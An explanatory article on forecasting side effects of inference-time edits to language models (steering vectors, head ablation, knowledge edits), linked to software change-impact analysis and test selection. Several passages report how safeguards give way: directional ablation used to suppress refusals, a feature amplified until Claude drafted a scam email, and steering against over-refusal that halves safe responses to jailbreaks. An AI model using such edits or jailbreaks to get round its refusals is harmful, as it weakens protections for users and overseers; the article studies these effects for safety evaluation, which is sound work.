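# Predicting side effects of inference-time edits to deployed models

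## Steering vectors, head ablation and knowledge edits: how a running model is changed

An inference-time edit changes how a trained language model behaves without training it further. Inference is the stage at which a finished model produces text for users. A developer might want the model to stop repeating itself, or to name the right prime minister after an election. Retraining for each such change is slow and expensive, and an edit can be much quicker. The edit may add a steering vector to the model's internal signals, switch off one of its components (head ablation) or rewrite a stored fact (a knowledge edit).

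Edits have side effects, which are unintended changes in behavior that the edit's purpose does not require. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) gives the example of steering a model toward concision, which can also make it sound less expert. Software engineers face a similar problem when they change working code. They use change-impact analysis to work out beforehand which parts of a program a change can affect, and regression testing to check afterwards that what used to work still does.

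### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, and a long answer takes thousands.

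A layer adds its output to the vector that came in and does not replace it. Anyone who follows a single token through the network therefore sees one running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with openly available weights, it is 1,024 numbers long, according to Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*

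Each layer has two parts. The first contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions: a head at the word "she" can bring in information from a name earlier in the sentence. The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

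$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x + b_{\text{up}}), \qquad \text{output} = W h + b$$

The middle vector $h$ is usually longer than the residual stream, which has 3,584 numbers in the Qwen model, and each entry of $h$ is a neuron. The output is a weighted sum of the columns of $W$, so each neuron contributes one fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation.

The numbers in $W$, $b$ and the other matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every user. Activations, such as $x$ and $h$, are the numbers that the model computes as it processes text, and they differ from token to token. Steering and head ablation change activations, while a knowledge edit changes weights.

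### The three edits

Steering adds a direction $u$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream at a chosen layer $\ell$:

$$x_\ell \leftarrow x_\ell + \alpha u$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behavior and a negative one weakens it. Ong and colleagues add the vector at every token of the prompt and the answer, and scale it by an extra factor that makes strengths comparable across layers.

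The direction usually comes from a difference of means. The developer collects prompts that express the behavior and prompts that suppress it, runs the model on both sets, and records the residual stream at the chosen layer. With $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ as the two averages,

$$u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}$$

The subtraction tends to cancel what the two sets have in common, but it leaves in whatever differs between them, including differences the developer did not intend. If the polite prompts are also longer, the "politeness" direction will partly represent length. The earliest version of the method used a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Averaging over many pairs gives more robust vectors (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026, *From Weights to Activations*). The paper also describes finding directions by direct optimization and with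 sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of directions, or features, many of which people can interpret.

Choosing which layer to steer takes trial and error. Ong and colleagues looked for the range of layers in which steering reliably changed the behavior, then picked one near the middle (layer 16 of 34 in one model, 22 of 48 in another and 13 of 28 in a third). Even so, only 47 to 52 of the 67 behaviors, depending on the model, responded to their own steering vector.

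A variant of steering removes a direction $u$ from the activation $x$ by computing $x \leftarrow x - u(u^\top x)$. Researchers have used it to suppress refusals, according to *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026). Adding a vector shifts the activation at every token by the same amount, whereas the size of the change from removal depends on how much of the direction was already present.

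Head ablation replaces the output of one attention head with a fixed value. If the heads in a layer produce outputs $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the layer normally adds their sum to the residual stream. Ablating head $k$ changes this to

$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_{i \neq k} a_i + c$$

where $c$ is zero, the head's average output or some other constant. Researchers mostly ablate heads to learn what they do, since an ability that disappears along with a head must have depended on it somehow. The same operation serves as an edit when a head contributes to something unwanted.

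A knowledge edit changes the weight matrix of an MLP:

$$W \leftarrow W + \Delta W$$

The best-known knowledge-editing methods are ROME and MEMIT, which *WAQS* (2026) describes as finding and overwriting the weights responsible for specific facts. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) classes ROME's change to the weights, $\Delta W$, as low-rank, so a few vectors are enough to specify it. In the simplest case, $\Delta W = u c^\top$, where $c$ responds to the pattern of neuron activity that the subject of the fact evokes ("the Eiffel Tower", say), and $u$ is what the edited layer adds when that pattern appears.

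A knowledge edit alters weights, so "inference-time" fits it less well than it fits steering vectors and head ablation. In practice, it still belongs with them because it needs a calculation for the fact in question but no training run over a dataset, and an operator can swap the changed matrix into a live service.

### When a weight edit is a steering vector

The line between editing weights and editing activations is thinner than it looks. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both as changes to a linear layer $Wh + b$. A steering vector turns $b$ into $b + \alpha u$, so steering at that point is exactly a change of bias. A weight edit adds $\Delta W h$, which depends on the input through $h$. If $\Delta W = u c^\top$, the addition is

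$$\Delta W h = (c \cdot h)\,u$$

This is a push along the fixed direction $u$, with a strength $c \cdot h$ that varies from token to token. If $c \cdot h$ came out the same for every token, the weight edit and an ordinary steering vector would be one and the same operation. (*WAQS* calls ROME's edits "input-independent". The matrix $\Delta W$ is indeed the same for every input, but the push it produces is not.)

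Other edits to activations can also be made by changing the weights. Removing a direction, given by a unit vector $u$, is a linear operation, so a developer can build it into the model by replacing each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - uu^\top W$. Setting a head's output to zero is equivalent to zeroing its part of the attention output matrix.

A case from November 2026 illustrates the equivalence. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient-based training. The small model was known to fall into loops, repeating the same reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. After Astra edited 0.016% of the weights, Qwen's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached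 the limit fell to 33.1%.

Barry reconstructed the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning, and took the difference of the average activations. That gave a loop direction $u$, by the same recipe that steering uses. It then changed columns $w_j$ of the MLP matrix in two layers:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - k\,(u^\top w_j)\,u$$

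With $k = 1$, a column no longer adds anything along $u$. Astra settled on $k = 6$, which reverses the contribution, so a column that added 2 units along the loop direction now subtracts 10. It made this edit to the 64 columns in each layer that had contributed most to looping. A random direction, tried as a control, raised accuracy on practice problems only from about 9% to 12.5%, while the loop direction with the final settings raised it to 55%.

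Every edited column changes by some multiple of $u$, so the whole edit has the form $uc^\top$. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) concluded that Astra's edit is activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations, and not a new way of editing weights. They then replaced Astra's choice of $c$ with a trained one and got a more effective edit, which is good evidence that they described the mechanism correctly.

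Barry reached a similar result by treating the choice of $c$ as an optimization problem. The push should be at least a set size on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones, with as little total change as possible. The solution matched Astra's score (51.7% against 50.9% on MATH-500 in Barry's runs) while changing an eighth as many weights. Keeping the push small on productive tokens is meant to limit side effects in advance, though only on the kinds of text in the sample.

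Astra's edit raised Qwen's math score by reducing looping and added little or no mathematical ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with its long "thinking" mode off, as it is by default. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that seldom loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

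Trained weight changes and steering vectors also behave very similarly as they get stronger, as Xu and colleagues found when they varied the strength of each in two models. With both methods, the pull toward the target concept at first grew roughly in proportion to strength, then levelled off. The model's ability to produce coherent, relevant text was highest near zero strength and declined in either direction. This suggests that editing weights instead of activations does not avoid the trade-off between a stronger pull toward the concept and coherent, relevant text.

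### Gated edits

The Qwen edit has a gate of sorts built in, because its push is strong on some tokens and weak on others. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, make the same point about MLP neurons in general, each of which they interpret as a "context-gated steering vector". Developers can also add a gate on purpose. A gated edit is one that applies only to requests that a classifier or other condition selects. For steering, the formula gains a factor $g$ between 0 and 1:

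$$x \leftarrow x + g\,\alpha u$$

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes CAST, an early method for steering a model only when the prompt meets a condition. A plain refusal vector made models refuse every request, including harmless ones. CAST adds a second vector that represents the condition, such as the prompt being about a forbidden subject. The software compares the prompt's activations with this vector once, during the first pass, and steers every token of the answer if the match is close enough. It does not check again if the content changes partway through the answer, so a wrong decision at the start affects the whole reply.

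*GAPS* (2026) describes later designs that recompute $g$ more often, at each token, and proposes a gate that also treats each entry of the vector separately. This gate steers an entry only if that entry separates the wanted concept from the unwanted one, and only while its current value looks more like the unwanted one.

Gating reduces how many requests an edit affects by applying it only to those a classifier selects. The selected requests still receive the full edit and any side effects it has. Any classifier will also select some requests it should have left alone and miss others.

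### Undoing, paying for and switching an edit

Ostermann and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning (further training on new data) and with prompting. They judged steering to be strong on reversibility, efficiency and specificity, but to offer weaker guarantees about the model's overall behavior. The three edits also differ from one another on these criteria.

| | Steering vector | Head ablation | Knowledge edit |
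|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Activations at a chosen layer | One head's output | An MLP weight matrix |
| How to undo it | Stop adding the vector | Restore the head's own output | Put the old matrix back |
| Cost of preparing it | Forward passes on contrasting prompts | Tests to find the right head | A calculation for each fact |
| Cost in use | One addition per token | Almost none | None |
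| Switching per request | Simple, if the serving software allows it | Simple, if the serving software allows it | Awkward, because all requests share the matrix |

All three kinds of edit can be reversed if the operator keeps the necessary data, which for a knowledge edit is either the original matrix or the change itself. In the small Qwen model, one MLP matrix holds about 3.7 million numbers, while a change of the form $uc^\top$ can be stored as 4,608 numbers and a steering vector as 1,024. Restoring a saved copy of the original matrix is safer than subtracting the change, because subtraction in a low-precision format can leave small rounding errors.

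Weight edits are harder than steering to switch on or off for individual requests. A server keeps one set of weights in memory and processes many users' tokens in a single forward pass. With steering, the software can add the vector only to the tokens of requests that need it, provided it tracks which tokens belong to which request. A changed weight matrix affects every request, so to confine the edit the operator has to run a second copy of the model or compute the extra term $(c \cdot h)u$ separately, which amounts to steering.

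All three edits require access to the model's internals. Anyone who has downloaded an open model has this access, but people who use a model through a company's app or API have it only if the company provides it.

### From a public demonstration to serving software

The first edit of this kind that many people tried was "Golden Gate Claude", which the AI company Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Its researchers had found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they strengthened it. When asked how to spend $10, the edited model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*).

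Anthropic also tested a steering interface with outside developers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek*, testers received access to a subset of Claude's features, with documentation and sample code. Anthropic described the interface as research, unsuitable for production use, and reserved the right to change or withdraw it at any time. In its follow-up study, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), the company reported mixed results and advised evaluating steered models carefully before deploying them.

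Steering is now an ordinary option for people who run open models themselves. Debian's manual page for the server program of llama.cpp, a popular tool for running models on one's own hardware, lists launch options for loading and scaling "control vectors", another name for steering vectors. Larger services often use vLLM, an open-source program built for speed. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, March 2026) explained that vLLM gave users little control over a model's internal states, which ruled out steering, and introduced a plug-in that adds it through a configuration file. *EasySteer* (2025), an earlier framework built on vLLM, reported running 11.4 times as fast as repeng, an older steering library.

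In its research on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, Anthropic amplified a single feature enough that the model drafted a scam email it would normally refuse to write. The company stressed that its users cannot do this. Steering still affects users of the later model Claude Fable 5, however, because one of that model's safeguards relies on it.

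## What counts as a side effect

A side effect is an unintended change that the edit's purpose does not require. It differs from the intended change, which is what the developer wanted, and from entailed changes, which must come with the intended one. It also differs from a failure of the edit, in which a change that should have happened did not.

A developer might make a knowledge edit after a company replaces its chief executive, Lang, with Ruiz, so that the model gives the new name. Some other answers then have to change too, but the rest should stay the same.

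| Question | Right result after the edit | A wrong result means |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the chief executive? | Changes to Ruiz | The edit failed |
| Who does the finance director report to? | Changes to Ruiz | The edit is incomplete |
| Who was chief executive in 2015? | Stays Lang | A side effect |
| Where is the company's head office? | Stays the same | A side effect |
| Is Lang on the board? | Unclear | Hard to say |

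An edit can be incomplete and also have side effects. The distinction matters in practice because fixing the first fault means extending the edit to more of the model's answers, while fixing the second means restricting it to fewer.

Questions like the last one in the table are common. Research on knowledge editing sorts other facts into "entailed" ones, which should change, and "neutral" ones, which should not. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that often nobody can say which group a fact belongs to. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they could live in several other places, and none stands out. Other facts only become more or less likely. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

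Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate how each new fact should change the probability of every related fact. They set the links between facts by hand (for instance, studying at an architecture school makes someone more likely to be an architect) and trained a small model on sentences about that world. After editing, the model's probabilities consistently differed from the calculated ones. Nobody has these correct probabilities for real models, so benchmarks for ripple effects, the changes that editing one fact causes in answers about others, work best with clear-cut cases.

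### Is sounding less expert part of being brief?

Style is harder to judge than facts. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, studied 12 style traits that developers often ask chatbots to show. They used prompts instead of steering vectors to make three models concise, expert, polite and so on, and had a language model compare each answer with a neutral one. If a prompt had no effect on a trait, the styled answer would win about half the comparisons on that trait. Answers from models told to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness.

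The lost expertise is a side effect if some other edit could make answers brief without causing it. Shorter answers nearly always leave out detail, so that loss is entailed by brevity. Sounding less expert seems avoidable, since a specialist can answer in one sentence and still sound like a specialist.

However, Cho and colleagues found concision and expertise hard to separate. When Llama 3 was instructed to be concise, its answers won 81% of comparisons on concision but 28% on expertise. Asking for both traits raised expertise to 71%, but concision fell to 48%, no better than a neutral answer. Adding a steering vector for expertise did worse on both, with 66% on expertise and 37% on concision. They suggest that expertise needs a minimum length. That may be true of expertise as their judge model scored it, but two failed attempts don't prove that the traits can't be combined, and they note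 that more sophisticated methods might succeed. On this evidence, the loss of expertise is better treated as a side effect with no known fix than as an inherent part of concision.

A simpler rule is to count any movement along a dimension that nobody asked to change. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) uses this rule and finds that models asked to make a text harder to read also make it more formal. The rule is easy to apply and works well as a first screen. But it also counts changes that the edit's purpose required, so someone still has to review the results and separate those out.

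### General, control and robust specificity

An edit is specific if it changes only what it should. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviors closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it also keeps those related behaviors when inputs are unusual or hostile.

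They tested steering meant to reduce over-refusal, a model's habit of refusing harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behavior to protect was refusing harmful requests. For the robustness test, they paired 25 jailbreaks (text written to get around a model's safeguards) with 100 harmful requests, placing the jailbreak before the request.

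The experiment covered five steering methods and four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for three of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the difference-of-means vector, a vector trained directly on example answers, and partial orthogonalization, which removes from the steering direction some of what it shares with genuine refusals.

| Test | No steering | Difference of means | Partial orthogonalization | Trained vector |
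|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 84% | 92% | 93% | 88% |
| Same, on a harder set from another source | 43% | 58% | 100% | 22% |
| General knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) | 55% | 48% | 54% | 47% |
| Responds safely to harmful requests | 97% | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| Responds safely when a jailbreak is added | 55% | 27% | 30% | 36% |

General and control specificity mostly held. The drops in general knowledge in this model were not statistically significant, and safety on plain harmful requests fell only slightly. Robust specificity failed with every method on every model. In this model, steering cut the share of safe responses to jailbreaks by a third to a half. A model can answer harmless requests without complying with jailbreaks, so this drop is a side effect in the strict sense.

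The trained vector also made over-refusal worse. The model answered 22% of the harder set of harmless requests, down from 43%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same method barely changed results on the harder set but cut the general knowledge score from 62% to 33%. A developer who checked only whether over-refusal had improved would have rejected the trained vector but accepted the other two without noticing their weakness to jailbreaks.

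Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in the Qwen model's activations and found that a harmful request with a jailbreak in front of it produces activations close to those of a harmless request. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore acts on disguised harmful ones too. Their evidence is a two-dimensional projection of one layer, which leaves out most of the information in the activations. Still, the explanation fits the pattern across methods.

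A second experiment had a similar result. Its vectors made models rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The Llama model did so between 52% and 57% of the time, depending on the method, up from 35%, and could still answer about as well from memory when it had no text. But its accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25% when the text was on a related topic but irrelevant, such as a sentence about the 1996 college basketball champions supplied with a question about the 1994 champions.

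### Changes that an average hides

Even a developer who tests the right behavior can miss a side effect by looking only at the overall score. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, presented at a 2025 workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference) steered models away from social stereotypes. In base models, which have only been pretrained, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes, and overall scores hid this. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning pushes unrelated behaviors closer together in the model's internal space. Since the chatbots people use are fine-tuned, a steering vector that worked as intended on a base model needs testing again on the version that will run.

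Accuracy can hide changes in the same way. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. After an edit, 40 right answers have turned wrong and 40 wrong answers have turned right. Accuracy is still 90%, so the net change is zero. The gross change is 80 questions, or 8% of the test. The 40 new errors are negative flips: items that the model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. The 40 new successes are positive flips. With $n_-$ negative flips and $n_+$ positive flips among $N$ questions,

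$$\text{net change} = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{N}, \qquad \text{gross change} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{N}$$

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of the number of flips. A model that scores 90% on the same 1,000 examples before and after an edit could have anywhere from 0 to 100 negative flips.

The term comes from research on model updates. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of photo software whose new version makes mistakes on a user's old photos that the previous version did not. It also compares two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point and were both 78.3% accurate, yet differed on 10.4% of the images. According to *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), Xie and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2021. In one of Sheng and Lu's own examples, the models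 were asked about the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 answered the howler monkey, although Qwen3 was about four points more accurate overall.

Published rates of negative flips are not always comparable. Yan and colleagues divide by all test items, which gives 40/1,000, or 4%, in the example above. Sheng and Lu divide by the items that the old model got right, which gives 40/900, or 4.4%. The two rates differ much more when the old model got most items wrong.

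Gains and losses can cancel out because a model's wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than its right ones, so a small disturbance changes the wrong ones more often. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Accuracy usually moved by less than two points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. In one compressed version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Enough of the changed wrong answers became right to offset the losses. An edit that slightly disturbs unrelated answers could produce the same balance.

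Some answers flip between right and wrong without any edit. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) ran 3,380 questions through a small model under different server settings. Restarting the server flipped 1.38% of the results, and sending the same questions in a different order flipped 1.72%. Storing part of the model's working memory at lower precision flipped 3.36%. Compared with one of the reference runs, that setting turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong, so accuracy barely changed. Flips after an edit are evidence of a side effect only if they exceed the background rate.

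The developer has to update the answer key for every intended and entailed change before counting negative flips. Otherwise, after the change of chief executive, a test that still expects "Lang" would record the intended change as a negative flip. In a test of steering, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports that the vector helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none. For general knowledge, it gives only averages, 42.3% before and 40.0% after, a difference within the margin of error. Those averages do not show how many individual answers changed.

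### Who decides what has to stay the same

Measurements can show that an edit changed a trait, but people have to decide whether the change counts as a side effect. If an edit meant to make answers brief also made them sound less expert, a legal research service would probably reject it, while an app that sends one-line reminders could accept it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that "unintended" is subjective. They prompted for each of 12 traits and measured the effect on all 12, much as researchers do for steering with a cross-effect matrix. They then chose five pairs in which the loss was statistically significant and seemed unexpected. It helps to write down, before testing an edit, which behaviors must stay fixed. Otherwise a team that likes the result can easily decide afterwards that sounding less expert was part of being brief.

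The list also needs limits on how much each measure can change. Rane allowed accuracy to move by one percentage point and flips to exceed the background rate by half a point. A medical product might need tighter limits, and a writing aid could use looser ones.

Some products even need to limit improvements. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment in which people sorted objects with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They could accept its recommendation or, at a cost, work out the answer themselves. Teams performed worse after updates that made the AI more accurate but introduced new kinds of error, probably because people had learned when to trust the old version. For a product like this, keeping errors where users expect them may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

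Researchers also have to choose which behaviors to check when they design a benchmark. *SteeringControl* (2025) separates the primary behavior that a method steers from secondary behaviors that might shift with it, and it can detect side effects only in the secondary behaviors it includes. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight checked fluency or general ability, and two looked at closely related behaviors, one of them only partly. None tested whether those behaviors held up under attack, which is when steering against over-refusal caused damage.

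## Change-impact analysis: which parts of a system a change can reach

A list of behaviors that must stay the same can grow to thousands of test questions. A developer comparing several layers and strengths for one steering vector would have to run every question on each combination. Programmers have the same problem with large test suites, and change-impact analysis helps them work out which tests they can skip.

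### Estimating an impact set

*A survey of code-based change impact analysis techniques* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual procedure. The programmer finds the code that the change will alter directly. An analysis tool then follows the program's dependencies from that code and returns an estimated impact set, which contains everything the change could affect. After the change, the programmer can compare this estimate with the actual impact set, everything the change affected.

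The tool reads the dependencies from a graph, such as a call graph, where each node is a function with arrows to the functions it calls. If a function that draws squares calls one that draws lines, a fault in the line function can also make the squares wrong. The tool therefore follows the arrows backwards from the changed function to its callers, then to their callers, and so on up to the tests.

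*A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (Musco, Monperrus and Preux, 2016) illustrates this with a small arithmetic program. A slightly altered version has four functions. `mul` multiplies two numbers, `pow` calculates powers by calling `mul` repeatedly, and `add` adds without using `mul`. `op` takes the name of an operation as text and looks up the matching function while the program runs, so the call graph has no arrow from `op` to `mul`. Suppose a programmer rewrites `mul`, and the new version drops minus signs.

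| Test | Does the call graph lead to `mul`? | Does the test run `mul`? | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mul(3, 4)` gives 12 | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| `mul(-3, 4)` gives −12 | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| `pow(-2, 3)` gives −8 | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| `add(2, 3)` gives 5 | No | No | Passes |
| `add(-2, 3)` gives 1 | No | No | Passes |
| `op("mul", -3, 4)` gives −12 | No | Yes | Fails |

With $E$ as the estimated set of affected tests and $A$ as the actual set,

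$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

The call graph picks out three tests, two of which fail, so precision is 2/3. Three tests fail in all, so recall is also 2/3. Low precision wastes time on tests that were never at risk, but low recall is more dangerous, because here the programmer would release a broken `op`. Running all six tests raises recall to 100% and lowers precision to 50%. An estimate that includes everything always has perfect recall, but Musco and colleagues call such predictions meaningless because they rule nothing out.

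Researchers tested call graphs on real software by making 17,000 faulty versions of ten Java projects and comparing the test failures each graph predicted with the actual failures. Graphs that included more kinds of dependency missed fewer failures, but their extra arrows also led them to predict failures that didn't happen, so the simplest graph had the best balance of precision and recall. *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction* (2015) addresses this problem by learning a weight for each arrow, which helps separate likely effects from merely possible ones.

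### Safe, dynamic and learned test selection

A method of choosing tests is safe if it picks every existing test that could reveal a fault in the changed program. Rothermel and Harrold gave an algorithm and proved it safe in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997). Before the change, the programmer runs all the tests and records which paths through the code each one takes. The algorithm then steps through the old and new versions side by side. Wherever the next statement differs, it selects all the tests that reached that point in the old version.

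One example is a function that averages the numbers in a file. Its three tests use an empty file, an invalid entry, and the numbers 1, 2 and 3. After changes to two lines deep inside the function, the algorithm selects the tests with the invalid entry and the three numbers. It skips the empty-file test, which never reaches those lines. If the programmer instead adds a check at the start of the function, the algorithm selects all three tests because they all run that part of the code.

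The proof relies on the idea that a test must give the same result as before if it runs the same statements in the same order under the same conditions. This requirement is demanding because everything except the code has to stay fixed, including the machine's settings and any outside data. A safe method also cannot be perfectly precise, because no algorithm can determine in general which tests will reveal a fault.

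The time that safe selection saves depends on the program. On seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines, Rothermel and Harrold's algorithm selected 55.6% of the tests on average. On a game program of about 49,000 lines, which runs a different routine for each command, it selected 4.8%. It always selected every test for 21 of the 41 single functions they applied it to.

Tests that run changed code often pass even when the change is faulty. In one faulty version of a text-replacement program, 4,658 of the 5,542 tests ran the changed code, but only 3 revealed the fault. Safe selection would have run all 4,658 and found it. A single test picked at random from those 4,658 would have had a 0.064% chance of revealing it.

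Recording every path through a large program is a lot of work. The Java tool Ekstazi uses a coarser method, dynamic file-level selection. It records which files each test uses when it runs and, after a change, selects the tests that used a changed file. If each function in the arithmetic example had its own file, Ekstazi would catch the `op` test that the call graph missed. It would select four tests, three of which fail, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 75%. On 32 open-source projects, Ekstazi cut testing time by 32% on average. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) improved on this method by considering whether a change alters what the code does. Their version selected 41.7% fewer tests than Ekstazi, with no loss of safety.

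Selecting tests by dependencies still left Facebook with too many to run. Its products share a small set of low-level libraries, so a change to one of those could in principle affect almost anything. *Predictive test selection*, a post on Facebook's engineering blog, reports that using dependencies alone would have meant running as many as a quarter of all tests for each change to the company's mobile code. Facebook instead trained a model on past code changes and their test results to estimate how likely each test was to fail after a new change, and ran only the tests most likely to fail.

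The accompanying paper, *Predictive Test Selection* (2018), reports that this halved the cost of testing. The system ran under a third of the dependent tests and caught over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. It caught a larger share of faulty changes because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to expose it. Up to one faulty change in 1,000 could still get past this stage, which Facebook could accept because it ran the full set of tests later, before the code reached users.

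Learned selection needs good test records, but many test failures come from flaky tests, which sometimes fail when the code hasn't changed. At Facebook such failures were about four times as common as real ones, and the company had to rerun failed tests to filter them out. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer et al., 2026) avoids test results altogether and trains a model on which tests programmers tended to change together with which code. On projects from BMW, Teamscale and GitLab, the model ordered tests almost as well as models trained on past failures. It scored 0.88 out of 1 on a measure of how early the ordered tests find faults.

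### Why the method breaks down in a neural network

A developer who wants to select tests for an edited language model in this way is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. Developers can list which parts of the system depend on which.
2. Parts that the change cannot reach behave as before.
3. Each test uses only some of the parts.

If all of this holds, a test that uses only unreached parts must give the same result, and the developer can skip it.

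Dependencies are easier to list in a transformer than in most software, because the architecture fixes them in advance and there are no hidden calls like the one from `op` to `mul`.

Parts of a model that an edit does not reach directly can still behave differently, because the edit can change their input. If a developer adds a steering vector at layer 16, the earlier layers process the prompt exactly as they did without the vector. But once the edit changes one token of the answer, that token becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so the earlier layers process different text. They still give the same output for the same input, but only if the server's results are repeatable. Rane's results were not repeatable after a restart.

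The argument fails at the claim that each test uses only some of the parts. Every prompt passes through every layer, and every layer after the edit reads the residual stream that the vector has altered. An unconditional steering vector is like the check at the start of the averaging function, which no test can avoid. Its safe impact set is the whole model, and safe selection selects every test. A developer could leave out only the checks that run on the prompt before the edit takes effect, such as a probe that reads layer 10.

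Head ablation has the same problem, since every token passes through the ablated head's layer. A knowledge edit does too, because it adds $(c \cdot h)\,u$ to an MLP's output, and this term is zero only if $c \cdot h$ is exactly zero. On unrelated text the term may be tiny, and most answers will probably stay the same, but safe selection can skip a test only if its result is certain not to change. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs, are a partial exception. An edit to one of those MLPs cannot affect a request that never uses it, although a long answer is likely to use most of them.

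Engineers at Google had described a similar problem in older machine-learning systems. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, called it the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In their example, a model makes predictions from many input signals. If the values of one signal shift and the model trains on the new data, its weights for all the other signals may change too.

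Inference-time edits involve no further training, but CACE still applies to them because the later layers keep their weights but receive different activations. With or without further training, the principle describes how far effects can spread, not how large they are. It doesn't imply that every behavior will get noticeably worse. The text-replacement program, for example, had only 3 failures in 4,658 tests.

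Sculley and colleagues also warn against stacking corrections, because each then depends on the ones beneath it. Steering vectors can depend on one another in the same way. If a team steers a model toward brevity and then tunes a politeness vector on the steered model, removing the brevity vector later may stop the politeness vector from working properly.

They suggest two ways to limit the damage. One is to monitor changes in a model's predictions separately for each group of inputs. The other is to isolate models from one another, which a gate can do for an edited model.

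### Ranking the tests

Even if a developer can't rule out any test, some tests are much more likely to fail than others. Facebook's system shows how many test runs a good ranking can save. Suppose a team has 10,000 test prompts and 30 candidate edits (five layers at six strengths each). Running every prompt on every candidate takes 300,000 answers. If the team runs only the 1,000 most relevant prompts on each candidate, and then all 10,000 on the winner, it needs 40,000.

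Facebook's ranking came from a large record of past changes and their results, but a team making its first steering vector has no such record. It also has no obvious equivalent of the shared history of tests and code that Jungwirth and colleagues used. Methods that forecast a vector's side effects can supply a ranking instead, but they can't be assumed to match Facebook's 99.9% without measurement.

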